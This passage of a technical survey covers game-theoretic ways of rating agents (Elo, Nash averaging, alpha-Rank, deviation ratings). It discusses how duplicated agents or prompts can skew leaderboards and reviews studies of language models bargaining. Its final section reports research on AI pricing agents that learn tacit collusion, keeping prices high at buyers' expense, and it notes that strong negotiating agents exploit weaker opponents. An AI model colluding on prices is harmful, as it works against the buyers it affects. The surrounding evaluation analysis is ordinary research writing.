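which is no more than 30 as long as *q* ≤ 4/9. Every such mixture is an equilibrium. Entropy is highest for the most even one, 5/9 tit-for-tat and 4/9 always-cooperate, which has 0.99 bits against 0.32 for the old mixed equilibrium.

So the maximum-entropy rule, which used to pick a benchmark with 94% always-defect, now picks one with none. Adding the new agent moved the two evaluations in opposite directions. The uniform score now favours always-defect, while the equilibrium consists entirely of agents that cooperate with each other. NE-regret does not separate the three agents, because always-defect also earns exactly 30 against the new benchmark, so all three have zero regret.

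The new benchmark is fragile as well. Suppose always-cooperate's estimated score against tit-for-tat came out at 29.9 instead of 30. Tit-for-tat would then do better than always-cooperate against any mixture that contains tit-for-tat or always-defect, and the new equilibria would all disappear. An error of a tenth of a point would make the rule go back to choosing the equilibrium with 94% always-defect. The survival test's guarantee covers each equilibrium separately but doesn't cover the rule that chooses among them.

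### Copies, averages and Elo

Adding a second copy of tit-for-tat changes the uniform scores to 24.75 for each tit-for-tat, 22.5 for always-cooperate and 22 for always-defect, which drops from first place to last.

Adding copies of an opponent can reverse the order of agents *a* and *b* by uniform score whenever neither dominates the other, that is, whenever each does better than the other against some opponent in the pool. The difference between their uniform scores is the average of *u*(*a*, *c*) − *u*(*b*, *c*) over the entries *c* in the pool, so enough copies of an opponent against which one agent does better will put that agent ahead.

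Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example. With payoffs of 1, 0 and −1, all three moves average zero. Adding a second rock to the pool raises paper's average to ¼ and lowers scissors' to −¼, while each rock still averages zero. An equilibrium evaluation gives rock, paper and scissors a probability of one third each in both games, with the two rocks sharing their third, and every move's expected payoff stays at zero.

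Duplicating test questions can also change how agents rank. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example in which three agents average 86, 85 and 84 over three tasks. If the evaluator splits the third task into two nearly identical versions, the averages become 84, 85 and 88, and the order reverses.

Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo introduced for chess, are a more elaborate kind of average. Each agent *i* has a rating *r*ᵢ, and the predicted probability that *i* beats *j* is

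1 / (1 + 10^((*r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ)/400)),

so a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. After each match, the system adds to *r*ᵢ a multiple, usually 16 or 32, of the difference between the result and the prediction. The ratings settle when each agent's predicted wins, added up over its opponents, equal its actual wins. Only these totals matter, and they depend on who the opponents were.

In another example from Balduzzi and colleagues, A beats B in 90% of matches, B beats C in 90%, and C beats A in 90%, so all three have equal Elo ratings. Adding a second copy of C lowers A's rating and raises B's. The published table gives −63 for A and 63 for B, but the ratings that make each agent's predicted total wins equal its actual total are about −72 and 72. With these recalculated ratings, Elo predicts that B beats A 70% of the time, although B wins only 10% of their matches.

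Elo can mispredict results even when no agent has been copied, because one number per agent cannot represent a cycle. For the three Go programs discussed earlier, Elo gave AlphaGo's policy version a 59% chance of beating the value version, but the policy version won only 30% of the time. Balduzzi and colleagues built a multidimensional Elo that uses more numbers per agent to represent cycles, and it picked the more likely winner in all three pairings. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* points out that someone can still manipulate this version by adding copies of agents.

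### Nash averaging

A rating method is clone-invariant if adding an exact copy of an agent leaves all other agents' ratings unchanged. Balduzzi and colleagues designed Nash averaging to have this property. They convert each win rate *p* to log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which makes the table zero-sum because one agent's log-odds against another are the negative of the other's. They then find the maximum-entropy equilibrium, which is a mixture of agents, and rate each agent by its average log-odds against that mixture. Agents in the mixture are rated zero, and all others are rated zero or below.

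Invariance holds because a copy of *c* has the same row and column as *c*. In any equilibrium of the original game, *c*'s probability can be split between the two copies in any way without changing the total probability that an agent meets *c*'s behaviour. No agent's payoff changes, so the result is an equilibrium of the larger game. Merging the copies likewise turns any equilibrium of the larger game into one of the original. So if the original has only one equilibrium, every rating stays the same.

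The published theorem does not exclude games with several equilibria, but it should, because copying an agent can change ratings in those games. Suppose X and Y draw with each other, while Z loses to X by 1 and to Y by 2. Any mixture of X and Y is an equilibrium, so the maximum-entropy rule gives them half each and Z's rating is −1.5. If a second copy of Y is added, the rule gives each of the three entries a third, and Z's rating falls to −1.67. X and Y stay at zero. In general, copying cannot displace the agents at the top, but it can change the ratings of those below them when there are exact ties. Such ties are unlikely in a large set of noisy results, but quite likely when each pair of agents has played only a few matches.

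Invariance also makes ratings less stable. When a single win rate crosses 50%, the rating of an agent outside that pairing can drop sharply. Balduzzi and colleagues describe three agents in a cycle and gradually strengthen the first. As long as the first loses slightly to the third, all three are rated zero. Once the first wins slightly, the equilibrium consists of that agent alone, and the second agent's rating drops from zero to −1.5, which corresponds to winning 18% of matches against the first.

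They applied the same idea to 20 agents on 54 Atari games by letting one player choose agents and the other choose games that are hard for those agents. The human baseline tied for first place. Their explanation is that the standard collection contains too many games that suit programs and too few that test specifically human skills. That may be right, but the method assumes that an opponent picks tasks to be hard for the agents, and nobody picks Atari games that way.

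### α-Rank

*α-Rank* replaces equilibrium with a model of evolution and works for any number of players. Each population starts with all its members using one agent. A single member switches to another agent, chosen at random, and the others then copy one another, with a preference for whichever agent earns more. If the new agent's payoff advantage is Δ, the population has *m* members and *α* is the strength of the preference, the chance that the new agent takes over completely is

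(1 − e^(−*α*Δ)) / (1 − e^(−*mα*Δ)),

or 1/*m* if Δ = 0. These chances define a random walk from one uniform population to the next. An agent's score is the share of time that the walk spends at it in the long run, calculated with a large *α*, so that worse agents almost never take over.

*α-Rank* always gives a unique result, and the time needed to compute it grows polynomially with the number of profiles, so it is practical where computing Nash equilibria is not. But the size of payoff differences has little effect on the result. In a biased version of rock-paper-scissors, the Nash equilibrium gives the three moves probabilities of 1/16, 5/8 and 5/16, while *α-Rank* gives them 1/3 each because each move can displace exactly one other.

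*α-Rank* is not clone invariant, meaning that copying an agent can change the ranking. If a second rock is added to rock-paper-scissors, paper can displace either rock, scissors can displace paper, and either rock can displace scissors. Two agents can now displace a population of scissors instead of one, so the walk leaves that population twice as fast. The long-run shares are 2/5 for paper and 1/5 each for scissors and the two rocks, so paper now ranks first, where before it tied with the others.

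The *α-Rank* result also depends on the number of populations. For symmetric two-player games, there is a version with one population, which compares what two agents earn when they meet each other. On the ten-round table, always-defect earns 14 and tit-for-tat 9, so always-defect gets nearly all the weight. The version with a separate population for each player compares the two agents against the same opponent. Its walk can settle in two states, one where both players use tit-for-tat and one where both use always-defect. A player who switches agents alone loses 16 points in the first state and 1 point in the second, so for a large *α* the walk spends nearly all its time in the first.

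### Copies in games that are not zero-sum

Nash averaging relies on the game being zero-sum. In other games, adding copies still leaves the set of equilibria essentially unchanged, by the splitting argument. However, the equilibria may have different payoffs, and adding copies can change which one the evaluator selects.

If the earlier table with only tit-for-tat and always-defect includes tit-for-tat twice, the two copies can share the probability equally in the equilibrium where everyone plays tit-for-tat. This raises that equilibrium's entropy from zero to 1 bit, while the entropy of the old mixed equilibrium rises only from 0.32 to 0.38 bits. The maximum-entropy rule therefore switches from a benchmark with 94% always-defect to one with none, and always-defect's NE-regret rises from 0 to 16. Much the same thing happened with always-cooperate, which is indistinguishable from tit-for-tat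 as long as nobody defects.

Liu and colleagues give a similar example with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each chooses to swerve or go straight. In the original game, the selected equilibrium has each driver swerve with probability 11/12. Adding a copy of "straight" changes the selected equilibrium to one in which one driver always swerves and the other never does.

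They address this with a different measure of entropy, which compares two agents by the average squared difference between their payoffs across everything the other players might do. If the difference is zero, the agents count as copies and share a single portion of the probability. The equilibrium search described earlier starts from the mixture that maximises this measure.

Another approach replaces Nash equilibrium with a concept that is easier to compute. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws one agent for each player from a known joint distribution and tells each player which agent to field. No player can expect to gain by committing to a fixed agent before the draw. Marris, Lanctot and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria*, proposed rating each agent by its expected payoff when the mediator recommends it. They selected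 the equilibrium with the highest entropy. Copying an agent affects entropy here too, so it can change which equilibrium is selected.

*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by selecting the ratings directly. An agent's deviation rating is the change in a player's expected payoff from always fielding that agent instead of following the mediator, which is zero or negative. The algorithm finds the distribution that makes the highest rating as low as possible. It fixes the ratings of the agents that keep it from going lower, then repeats the step for the remaining agents until every agent has a rating. Each step is a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly.

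In the table with tit-for-tat and always-defect, the mediator recommends tit-for-tat to both players with probability 1/17 and always-defect to both otherwise. A player who follows the recommendations earns (30 + 16 × 10)/17 = 11.18 on average. A player who always chooses tit-for-tat earns (30 + 16 × 9)/17 = 10.24, and one who always chooses always-defect earns (14 + 16 × 10)/17 = 10.24. Both agents are therefore rated 10.24 − 11.18 = −0.94.

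Adding a second tit-for-tat changes neither number. Its deviation condition duplicates an existing one, and the extra profiles it creates have the same payoffs as existing profiles, so the mediator can achieve the same sets of deviation gains as before. The proof holds for any number of players and does not require the game to be zero-sum. It also covers adding an agent that randomises among existing agents. The new agent's rating is the average of theirs, weighted by the probability with which it plays each one. In the example with X, Y and Z, Z's deviation rating is −2 with or without the copy.

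| Method | Games it applies to | Clone invariant? |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform score | Any | No |
| Elo | Two-player, win or lose | No |
| Nash averaging | Two-player zero-sum | Yes, if there is one equilibrium |
| Maximum-entropy Nash equilibrium | Any | Not outside zero-sum games |
| *α-Rank* | Any | No |
| Equilibrium ratings of Liu and colleagues | Any | Yes |
| Deviation ratings | Any | Yes |

Marris and colleagues tested how much an evaluator could influence the results by choosing the pool. They used a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which both players lose if they make the same move, and filled the pool with agents that mixed the three moves in different proportions. The uniform score ranked rock first when the agents were spread evenly, and scissors first when most of them played close to pure paper. Deviation ratings ranked all the agents equally in each pool.

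Ties like this are common with equilibrium methods. On LiveBench, a benchmark of 18 task categories, four models from 2024 tied for first place under deviation ratings: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each excelled at a different kind of task. A four-way tie is of little help to a buyer who wants one model, but it is arguably more accurate than a ranking that depends on how many tasks of each kind the benchmark happens to include.

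### Redundant prompts in language-model evaluation

Public leaderboards that let users submit prompts are vulnerable to copying because anyone can submit the same kind of prompt many times. Liu and colleagues studied this in a three-player game, using the 17 models and 500 prompts mentioned earlier. One player chooses a prompt, and the other two, the "king" and the "rebel", each choose a model to answer it. A judge compares the answers, which gives the king a payoff between −1 and 1. The rebel receives the negative of that payoff, except that it always receives −1 for choosing the same model as the king. The prompt player receives the size of the king's win or loss, and so prefers prompts that separate the models. A model's rating is what the king would gain by switching to it at equilibrium, so the best possible rating is zero.

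Before copies were added, the equilibrium rankings were close to the Elo rankings, with a few models one or two places higher or lower. The researchers then tried to lower the rank of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was first, by adding copies of existing prompts, mostly those on which it did worst. Its Elo rank fell a long way with 250 extra prompts. With 500, which doubled the size of the prompt set, it was still first under both of their equilibrium methods, although under one of them it had been tied with two other models from the start. When they replaced their measure of entropy with the ordinary one, the rankings were no longer invariant to added copies, so the result depended on their measure.

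For exact copies, this outcome follows from the mathematics, and the experiment mainly shows that the computation works at this scale. The test with near-copies is more informative because the guarantee no longer applies. Liu and colleagues added up to 1,000 adversarial prompts and shifted their payoffs by random amounts of at most 0.01. The equilibrium rankings changed only gradually, while Elo became increasingly skewed. However, these copies were very close. The judge's individual verdicts move in steps of a half, so rewording a prompt could easily change its payoff by more than 0.01.

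The judge was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which also ranked first. It rated each pair of answers eight times, four times in each order, which guards against a preference for whichever answer is shown first but not against a preference for its own writing. Liu and colleagues warn that self-preference may have affected the results, and that nobody should read the rankings as an objective assessment of the models. This possible bias is a serious problem for the claim that Gemini 1.5 Pro was the best of the 17 models. It matters much less for the claim about copies, because copying prompts leaves the equilibrium ratings unchanged whether or not the verdicts are biased.

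### What clone invariance does not protect against

Exact copies are rare in practice, but developers release families of related models. A weaker model from the same family is a different agent, so no guarantee applies to it. In one of the equilibria that Liu and colleagues computed, each of the three top models gained most from comparisons with models of its own family. They suggest that developers may choose which models to release partly by how well those models compare with the developer's own earlier or smaller ones. A developer could therefore raise a model's rating by adding weaker models from the same family to the pool.

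If a developer enters one agent twenty times and each entry plays its own matches, the twenty rows of estimated payoffs will differ because of sampling error, and the luckiest entry will look stronger than the agent is. An equilibrium calculation may then put most of its weight on that entry. Pooling the matches of identical entries removes the problem, but the evaluator has to know which entries are identical.

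Adding a new kind of opponent can change any of these ratings. When always-cooperate joins tit-for-tat and always-defect, the deviation ratings of the original two fall from −0.94 to −3.32, because the mediator can now offer an arrangement with higher payoffs in which one player exploits the other in about 60% of matches. The original two remain tied, but this is not guaranteed in general. In the rock-paper-scissors variant, when Marris and colleagues left out the agents that relied mainly on scissors, the cycle disappeared and paper became the stronger choice. Balduzzi and colleagues describe the same problem in Nash averaging as "garbage in, garbage out". The method weights opponents based only on the agents in the pool, so it cannot account for a weakness that none of them exploits.

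Some evaluators have good reason not to want clone invariance. If nine in ten of the agents that a firm will meet run the same model, a method that counts those nine as one discards information about the market. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* similarly objects that if copies of a task make no difference, an evaluator can no longer repeat a task to give it more weight. Balduzzi and colleagues concede that their method takes control away from the user, who may have good reason to disagree with the weights it produces. If an evaluator instead weights opponents by their deployed shares, entering an agent twice doesn't change the score, provided that the two entries split that agent's share.

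## Bargaining between language models

Smithline and colleagues at the University of Michigan applied the full procedure, from payoff table to bootstrap, to language models that bargain. They analysed one pool of only language models and a larger one that also included trained policies and hand-written rules. Comparing the two shows how much a model's standing depends on the other agents in the pool.

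### The Michigan game and its agents

In the Michigan game, two agents divide a set of items within three or five rounds. Each agent knows its own values for the items but not the other's. Each also has an outside option, which is the payoff it gets if they reach no deal. Discounting makes a deal worth less the later they reach it.

Suppose there are two books and two lamps, and agent A values each book at 20 and each lamp at 30. An offer of one book and one lamp is worth 50 to A. If A's outside option is worth 45, A should prefer the deal to the outside option in the first round. If payoffs shrink by 10% per round and the outside option keeps its value, the same deal is worth 40.5 in the third round, and A should turn it down. To judge an offer, A has to multiply, add, discount and compare, and a mistake at any step can lead it to accept a bad deal.

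Smithline and colleagues wrote prompts at seven levels of increasing strategic guidance. They combined some of these prompts with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to make nine agents. The larger pool also contained six other agents, including R-NaD, the self-play method with the third-lowest regret in Li and Wellman's test, and "tough", a rigid hand-written rule.

Each pair of agents met in about 200 settings, and the researchers recalculated the results on 1,000 bootstrap samples. If each setting produced one match, the general error bound given earlier would guarantee the payoffs of 15 agents only to within about 15% of the payoff range. Some agents in this game have regrets near 50, so the range is at least about 50 points and the margin of error would be at least about 7.5 points. The bootstrap is therefore needed to judge small differences between agents.

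### Is o3-mini dominant?

OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025, had the lowest regret in both pools:

| Agent | Regret among nine language models | Regret among all 15 agents |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.06 | 0.84 |
| Runner-up | 17.43 | 3.21 (R-NaD) |
| Tough | Not in the pool | Near 50 |

Agents in the equilibrium mixture have zero regret in any single table, so the lowest average regret, o3-mini's 0.06, is above zero because it is averaged over resampled tables. Since regret cannot be negative, o3-mini's regret was above one point in at most 6% of the samples. The next agent's average regret is much higher, which suggests that the equilibrium usually consisted of o3-mini alone.

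That is strong evidence that o3-mini was the best reply to itself among the nine language models, but much weaker evidence that it was dominant. If everyone else fields o3-mini, regret depends only on results against o3-mini, so the test involves eight comparisons, one for each alternative. Dominance requires o3-mini to do at least as well as each of the eight alternatives against each of the nine opponents, a total of 72 comparisons. An agent could pass those eight and fail many of the other 64 without any effect on its regret.

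In the larger pool, o3-mini is not dominant. The only strong best response to it is R-NaD, so everyone using o3-mini is not an equilibrium. Against the Claude agents, the best response can be the tough rule rather than o3-mini.

Yet o3-mini still has a lower average regret than R-NaD. This would make sense if each were the better reply to the other. Let *g* be the number of points by which R-NaD outscores o3-mini when the opponent is o3-mini, and let *h* be the number by which o3-mini outscores R-NaD when the opponent is R-NaD. If the equilibrium mixes only these two agents, it fields R-NaD with probability

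*g* / (*g* + *h*).

With *g* = 4 and *h* = 6, for example, R-NaD has a 40% share. Both agents then have zero regret, and neither dominates the other.

The result supports o3-mini as a safe choice for a player who expects the other side to choose shrewdly from these 15 agents. A player who knows which agent the other side will use can sometimes do better with an agent other than o3-mini.

### Why one Claude agent rose in the ranking

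In a pool of only the nine language models, a variant of Claude Sonnet 3.7 labelled c-6 ranked eighth by regret. In the larger pool, it was nearly tied for second among the same nine. Its results against the other eight were the same in both pools, but its rank changed because the equilibrium gave weight to different opponents.

Suppose the new equilibrium fields R-NaD with probability *q* and o3-mini otherwise. The lead of some other language model *x* over c-6 is then

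(1 − *q*) [*u*(*x*, o3-mini) − *u*(c-6, o3-mini)] + *q* [*u*(*x*, R-NaD) − *u*(c-6, R-NaD)].

If the old equilibrium was o3-mini alone, the first bracket equals *x*'s former lead over c-6. It is positive for every agent that used to rank above c-6, and adding agents to the pool does not change it. So c-6 can overtake *x* only if it does better than *x* against R-NaD. With *q* = ½, c-6's advantage over *x* against R-NaD must be larger than its disadvantage against o3-mini.

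The likely explanation is therefore that c-6 bargains relatively badly with o3-mini and relatively well with R-NaD. Regret alone doesn't show which part of c-6's behaviour is responsible. For instance, c-6 might hold out for better terms, and so lose deals with o3-mini but protect itself against R-NaD. To test this, an evaluator could compare how often c-6 reaches a deal with each opponent, in which round, and on what terms.

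c-6 first came eighth and later came close to second, and neither result is enough to call it a poor or a good negotiator. The first result matters more to a buyer who expects to face o3-mini, and the second to someone who expects the other side to use a specially trained bargaining program.

### The tough rule

The tough rule can be a best response to the Claude agents even though its regret in the larger pool is near 50. A rigid negotiator earns a lot when its opponent gives in, but gets only its outside option when the opponent refuses. Its regret is high because it does badly against the agents that make up the equilibrium, and its success against Claude barely lowers that regret if Claude agents have a low probability in the equilibrium.

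Suppose a rigid agent earns 100 from opponents that give in and 20 from opponents that refuse, while a flexible agent earns 70 from either. If the equilibrium contains only opponents that refuse, the flexible agent has zero regret and the rigid one has a regret of 50. But the rigid agent is still the best response to an opponent that gives in. It also earns more on average against a mixed population if the share *s* of opponents that give in is greater than 5/8, because 100*s* + 20(1 − *s*) is then greater than 70.

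The Claude agents' weakness came from an arithmetic error. An agent that overestimates the value of an offer, or underestimates its outside option, can accept a deal that leaves it worse off than no deal. In the example with books and lamps, an agent that failed to discount the third-round offer would value it at 50 instead of 40.5 and accept it, ending up 4.5 points below its outside option. A negotiator that keeps making poor offers exposes such an error repeatedly, whereas one that makes reasonable offers may never expose it, because most of its offers are worth accepting anyway.

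This is a good reason to include some agents that nobody would want to deploy. Smithline and colleagues draw the same lesson in the abstract of their 2025 workshop version, saying that the tough rule exposed systematic weaknesses in both the Gemini and the Claude models. The uniform score is a poor way to use such results because it counts the same weakness once for each Claude agent in the pool. The individual payoffs are more useful because they show which models need correcting.

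This kind of error should also be easier to fix than a poor bargaining strategy. A developer could require the agent to calculate the value of each offer with a program before answering. If that removed the error, the tough rule might stop being the best response to Claude, even with no other change in how Claude bargains.

### A cycle among providers

The best responses in the Michigan study form a cycle among providers. The best response to one company's agents can come from a second company, and tracing best responses from company to company eventually leads back to the first. A firm choosing a provider for its negotiations would therefore need to know which provider its counterpart uses.

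In a single payoff table, a cycle of strict best responses rules out a dominant agent. A cycle in a graph built from many bootstrap samples may not support the same conclusion, because its arrows may come from different samples. If each arrow in a three-arrow cycle appears in 90% of the samples, the whole cycle appears in at least 70%. If each appears in only 60%, the whole cycle may not appear in any sample.

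The cycle is consistent with o3-mini's low regret because arrows in the cycle can start from agents outside the equilibrium. For example, o3-mini could be the best reply to itself while another OpenAI model did badly against a competitor's agent.

The evidence for a cycle is also stronger for these particular agents than for the three companies that made them. Each company is represented by a few models with particular prompts, and correcting Claude's arithmetic could change the direction of some of the arrows.

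### Prompts, models and the workshop version

The researchers chose by hand which prompts to enter in the meta-game, so the ranking of models depends partly on how well those prompts suited each model. Smithline and colleagues found that more strategic guidance reduced blatant mistakes, so a model with a less helpful prompt could look like a worse negotiator than it is. Entering all four models at all seven levels would remove this choice, but it would fill the pool with near-copies. It would also produce 28 agents and 406 pairs, compared with 45 pairs for nine agents.

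In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and sent a Claude agent to trade for one they would enjoy. When the researchers reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, the choice of model affected the negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. This makes it less likely that a few badly chosen prompts explain all of the large gaps in the Michigan study, although the book market used only Claude models and its instructions differed from those in the Michigan study.

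*Project Swap* also points to the difficulty of learning what a user wants, which the Michigan game leaves out by giving each agent definite values for the items. The book-trading agents had to work out their users' preferences from a five-minute chat, and their rankings of ten books agreed with the users' own on 61% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Anthropic found that the trading itself went well and that the market fell short mainly because the agents didn't know enough about their users. A payoff table based on known values can therefore show which agent bargains better, but not necessarily which would serve a user best.

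The 2025 workshop abstract made a broader claim than the full results support, crediting two OpenAI models, o3-mini and GPT-4o, with the lowest exploitability and the best trade-off between welfare and fairness. In the full results, o3-mini is more than 17 points ahead of every other language model in the smaller pool, so the case for o3-mini does not extend to OpenAI's models as a group. R-NaD's success as a reply to o3-mini also shows that an opponent can still take advantage of a model with low exploitability.

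All the language models in the study date from early 2025 or before, and their developers have replaced them several times since, so the rankings don't show which model to use now. The explanations for the rankings, such as an arithmetic error or a change in the equilibrium, are more likely to remain useful.

### Yale's 15,000 negotiations

On 5 December 2026, Yale University's weekly news roundup featured an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models, according to Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026). Yale's summary did not name the models or the winner. The analysis is almost certainly from *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, April 2026), which comes mainly from Yale and covers the same number of models and negotiations.

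The models were o3, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Most are slightly newer than those in the Michigan study, though also from 2025. The game is simpler: a buyer with a private maximum price and a seller with a private minimum haggle over a single item. The seller posts a price first, and the two then take turns for up to ten rounds. They make binding offers through structured commands and can send messages separately, so a price mentioned in conversation can't be mistaken for an offer.

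Each model played buyer and seller against every model, including itself, which made 25 pairings. Every pairing negotiated over the same 600 listings. In 400 of them, the buyer's maximum was at least as high as the seller's minimum, so a deal could benefit both. The difference between these two limits is the surplus, and the agreed price determines how the two sides share it. In the other 200 listings, any deal would leave at least one side worse off.

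For the 400 listings where a deal was possible, the results were:

| Model | Buyer's share of surplus | Buyer's deal rate | Seller's share of surplus | Seller's deal rate | Average score over both roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 98.0% | 77.0% | 95.6% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 96.7% | 72.6% | 91.7% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 94.0% | 57.7% | 95.2% | 43.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | about 94% | 49.6% | about 92% | 39.4% |
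| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 86.4% | 57.6% | 94.9% | 37.9% |

Bergemann and colleagues score each role by multiplying the share of surplus by the deal rate. The last column averages the two scores, which suits a player equally likely to buy or sell. The top two models are the same in both roles, but the order of the other three changes. DeepSeek-V3 is third as a buyer and last as a seller.

Sellers took about 63% of the surplus on average. Their advantage comes partly from the rule that the seller names the first price, but it also depends on the models. The seller took 51.5% when DeepSeek-V3 bargained with itself and 67.7% when o3 did.

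#### What an equilibrium would add

Bergemann and colleagues rank the models in their benchmark by a uniform score and do not compute an equilibrium. They report results for each pairing, so another analyst could compute one.

The calculation would be fairly simple, because the two shares of the surplus always add up to 100%. Apart from failed negotiations, the game is therefore constant-sum once the two roles are averaged. Everyone fielding o3 is then an equilibrium if and only if o3 averages at least half of the surplus across the two roles against each opponent.

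The averages make this likely but don't prove it. Averaged over both roles, o3 took 62.1% of the surplus against its five opponents. One of those opponents was o3 itself, against which its average share must be 50%, so it took about 65% against the other four. It could have taken less than half against Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, only if it averaged more than 70% against the remaining three.

Even if o3 passed this test, it might not be dominant, because another model could get more than o3 out of a weak opponent, as the tough rule did with Claude.

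#### Errors that only one opponent exposed

The 200 listings without a mutually beneficial deal show how the choice of agent pool affects a result. Averaged over five buyers, GPT-4.1 as a seller accepted a price below its own minimum in 2.3% of these negotiations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 1.9%. When the buyer was o3, the rates were 11.5% and 9.5%, exactly five times the averages, so both sellers made all of these errors against o3. Without o3 in the pool, both would have had an error rate of zero.

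Agents in this study had instructions to calculate their payoff before accepting an offer, which may help explain why they accepted a losing price in fewer than 1% of negotiations where a good deal was available. Comparing one price with one limit is also easier than adding up the values of several items. The errors against o3 show that such precautions can work with most opponents but fail with a persistent one.

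#### What the strongest bargainer did

As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its minimum price, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then conceded faster than any other seller, giving up on average 55% of its remaining margin per round. As a buyer, it conceded more slowly than any other model. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded the fastest as a buyer, ended its negotiations soonest, and had the smallest share of the surplus and the lowest deal rate.

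Bergemann and colleagues interpret o3's selling strategy as price discrimination, which means charging different buyers different prices based on their willingness to pay. A seller that opens high can lower its price until the buyer accepts. This interpretation fits the results, in which o3 took 88.4% of the surplus from Gemini 2.5 Flash but 67.7% from a copy of itself. The stronger models also took a similar share whatever the item's price. Across five price bands, o3's share as a buyer ranged from 44% to 50%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 17% for the cheapest items to 30% for the most expensive.

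However, five models are too few to separate the effect of a high opening price from o3's other differences from the rest. All five received the same advice, which included opening aggressively. A better test would fix o3's opening price at different levels and let it bargain freely afterwards. It would also include buyers that walk away from extreme prices, because a high opening is less risky in a pool where most buyers stay and bargain.

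### Individual success and joint welfare

In the Michigan study, agents that did well for themselves also tended to produce higher joint welfare, the total payoff of the two sides. This is plausible when several items are at stake, because an agent can help itself by finding an exchange that also helps its opponent. Suppose agent B values each book at 35 and each lamp at 15, while A still values them at 20 and 30. If each takes one book and one lamp, both get 50. If A takes the lamps and B takes the books, A gets 60 and B gets 70. The second division is also fair by the study's measure, envy-freeness, because neither agent would prefer the other's items.

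A negotiation over a single price offers no such exchanges. A deal creates the same surplus at any price between the buyer's and seller's limits, so joint welfare depends only on which deals the agents reach. Across the five models in the Yale results, buyers that took a larger share of the surplus also had higher deal rates. Among sellers, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the second-largest share but had the lowest deal rate, which suggests that it lost some deals by holding out for a better price.

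Training can also improve individual success at the expense of joint success, so the two are not linked in all skilled negotiators. Bergemann and colleagues trained two small Qwen3 models on negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had played against itself. This roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but reduced their deal rates. Further training by reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1 brought the deal rates back up but lost some of the gain in surplus. The researchers blame the reward, which did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a bad deal.

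Joint welfare can also rise while the weaker side loses. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* covers more than 5,000 games with over 30 models, in which agents allocated items, negotiated treaties or divided a public budget. More capable agents increased joint efficiency, but they also extracted more from weaker opponents, and play shifted from fair to exploitative within the range of current frontier models. The treaty game was the least sensitive to differences in capability. For example, if each side used to get 50 and a stronger agent raises the total to 120 but takes 80, joint welfare rises by 20 while the weaker side loses 10. An evaluator who wants to know whether better negotiators benefit everyone therefore needs to report each side's payoff as well as the total.

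## Price competition and tacit collusion

Agents that set prices can both do well at the buyers' expense, whereas agents in a negotiation divide the gains between themselves. Tacit collusion occurs when sellers keep prices above the competitive level without communicating, often because each expects rivals to respond to a price cut with their own. In a study presented at the multi-agent systems conference AAMAS in 2026, Luo and colleagues used a meta-game to test whether firms would choose pricing agents that collude.

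### The repeated pricing game

In the basic version, two firms sell similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. In every round both set a price at the same moment, and each then sees both prices. If the prices are *p*₁ and *p*₂, firm 1 sells

*d*₁ = e^(8 − 4*p*₁) / (e^(8 − 4*p*₁) + e^(8 − 4*p*₂) + 1)

units and earns (*p*₁ − 1)*d*₁. The 1 in the denominator represents buyers who buy from neither firm.

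In a single round, both firms would charge about 1.47 in equilibrium and earn 0.22 each. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge about 1.92 for each product and earn 0.34 on each. But when one firm charges 1.92, the other earns the most by charging about 1.66, which gives it 0.41 and leaves the first with 0.20. The game is structured like a prisoner's dilemma with many possible moves, and repetition again lets agents react to each other.

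The collusion index places the firms' average profit *r* on a scale between the competitive profit *r*_N and the monopoly profit *r*_M:

collusion index = (*r* − *r*_N) / (*r*_M − *r*_N).

The index is 0% when the firms compete fully and 100% when they earn as much as a monopolist. An average profit of 0.28 gives a value of about 50%.

### Matched learners and chosen agents

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence that programs collude. Its agents used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of estimated future profits, with one entry for each price the agent could charge after each pair of prices in the previous round. With 15 possible prices, the table has 15³ = 3,375 entries. The agent normally charges the price with the highest estimate. After each round, it moves the estimate for the price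 it charged part of the way towards the profit it just earned plus a discounted estimate of its later profits. The learning rate is the fraction of the way it moves.

Pairs of Q-learners consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. They also learned to respond to a price cut by lowering their prices for a while, then gradually returning to high ones. But learning this took about 1.5 million rounds, and the learners in each pair had identical settings and trained against each other. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) describes their exploration during training as a "costless pre-game".

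Such an experiment shows that two matched learners can drift into collusion, but it leaves open whether a firm would want to use such a learner, since a rival might deploy an agent that exploits it. According to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), den Boer and colleagues raised this objection in 2022, treating the choice of algorithm as a meta-game and arguing that Q-learning may not be a stable choice in it.

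Luo and colleagues tested the objection experimentally. Their agents train in advance at no cost, then play against opponents they did not train with, and every round against those opponents counts towards their profit. If both firms choosing colluding agents is an equilibrium, collusion is rational, at least when firms can choose only from the agents in the pool.

Q-learners' profits depend heavily on whether they face the opponent they trained with. When researchers paired separately trained Q-learners and did not let them adapt, most pairs earned less than they would have by charging the competitive price.

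### Starting policies and learning rates

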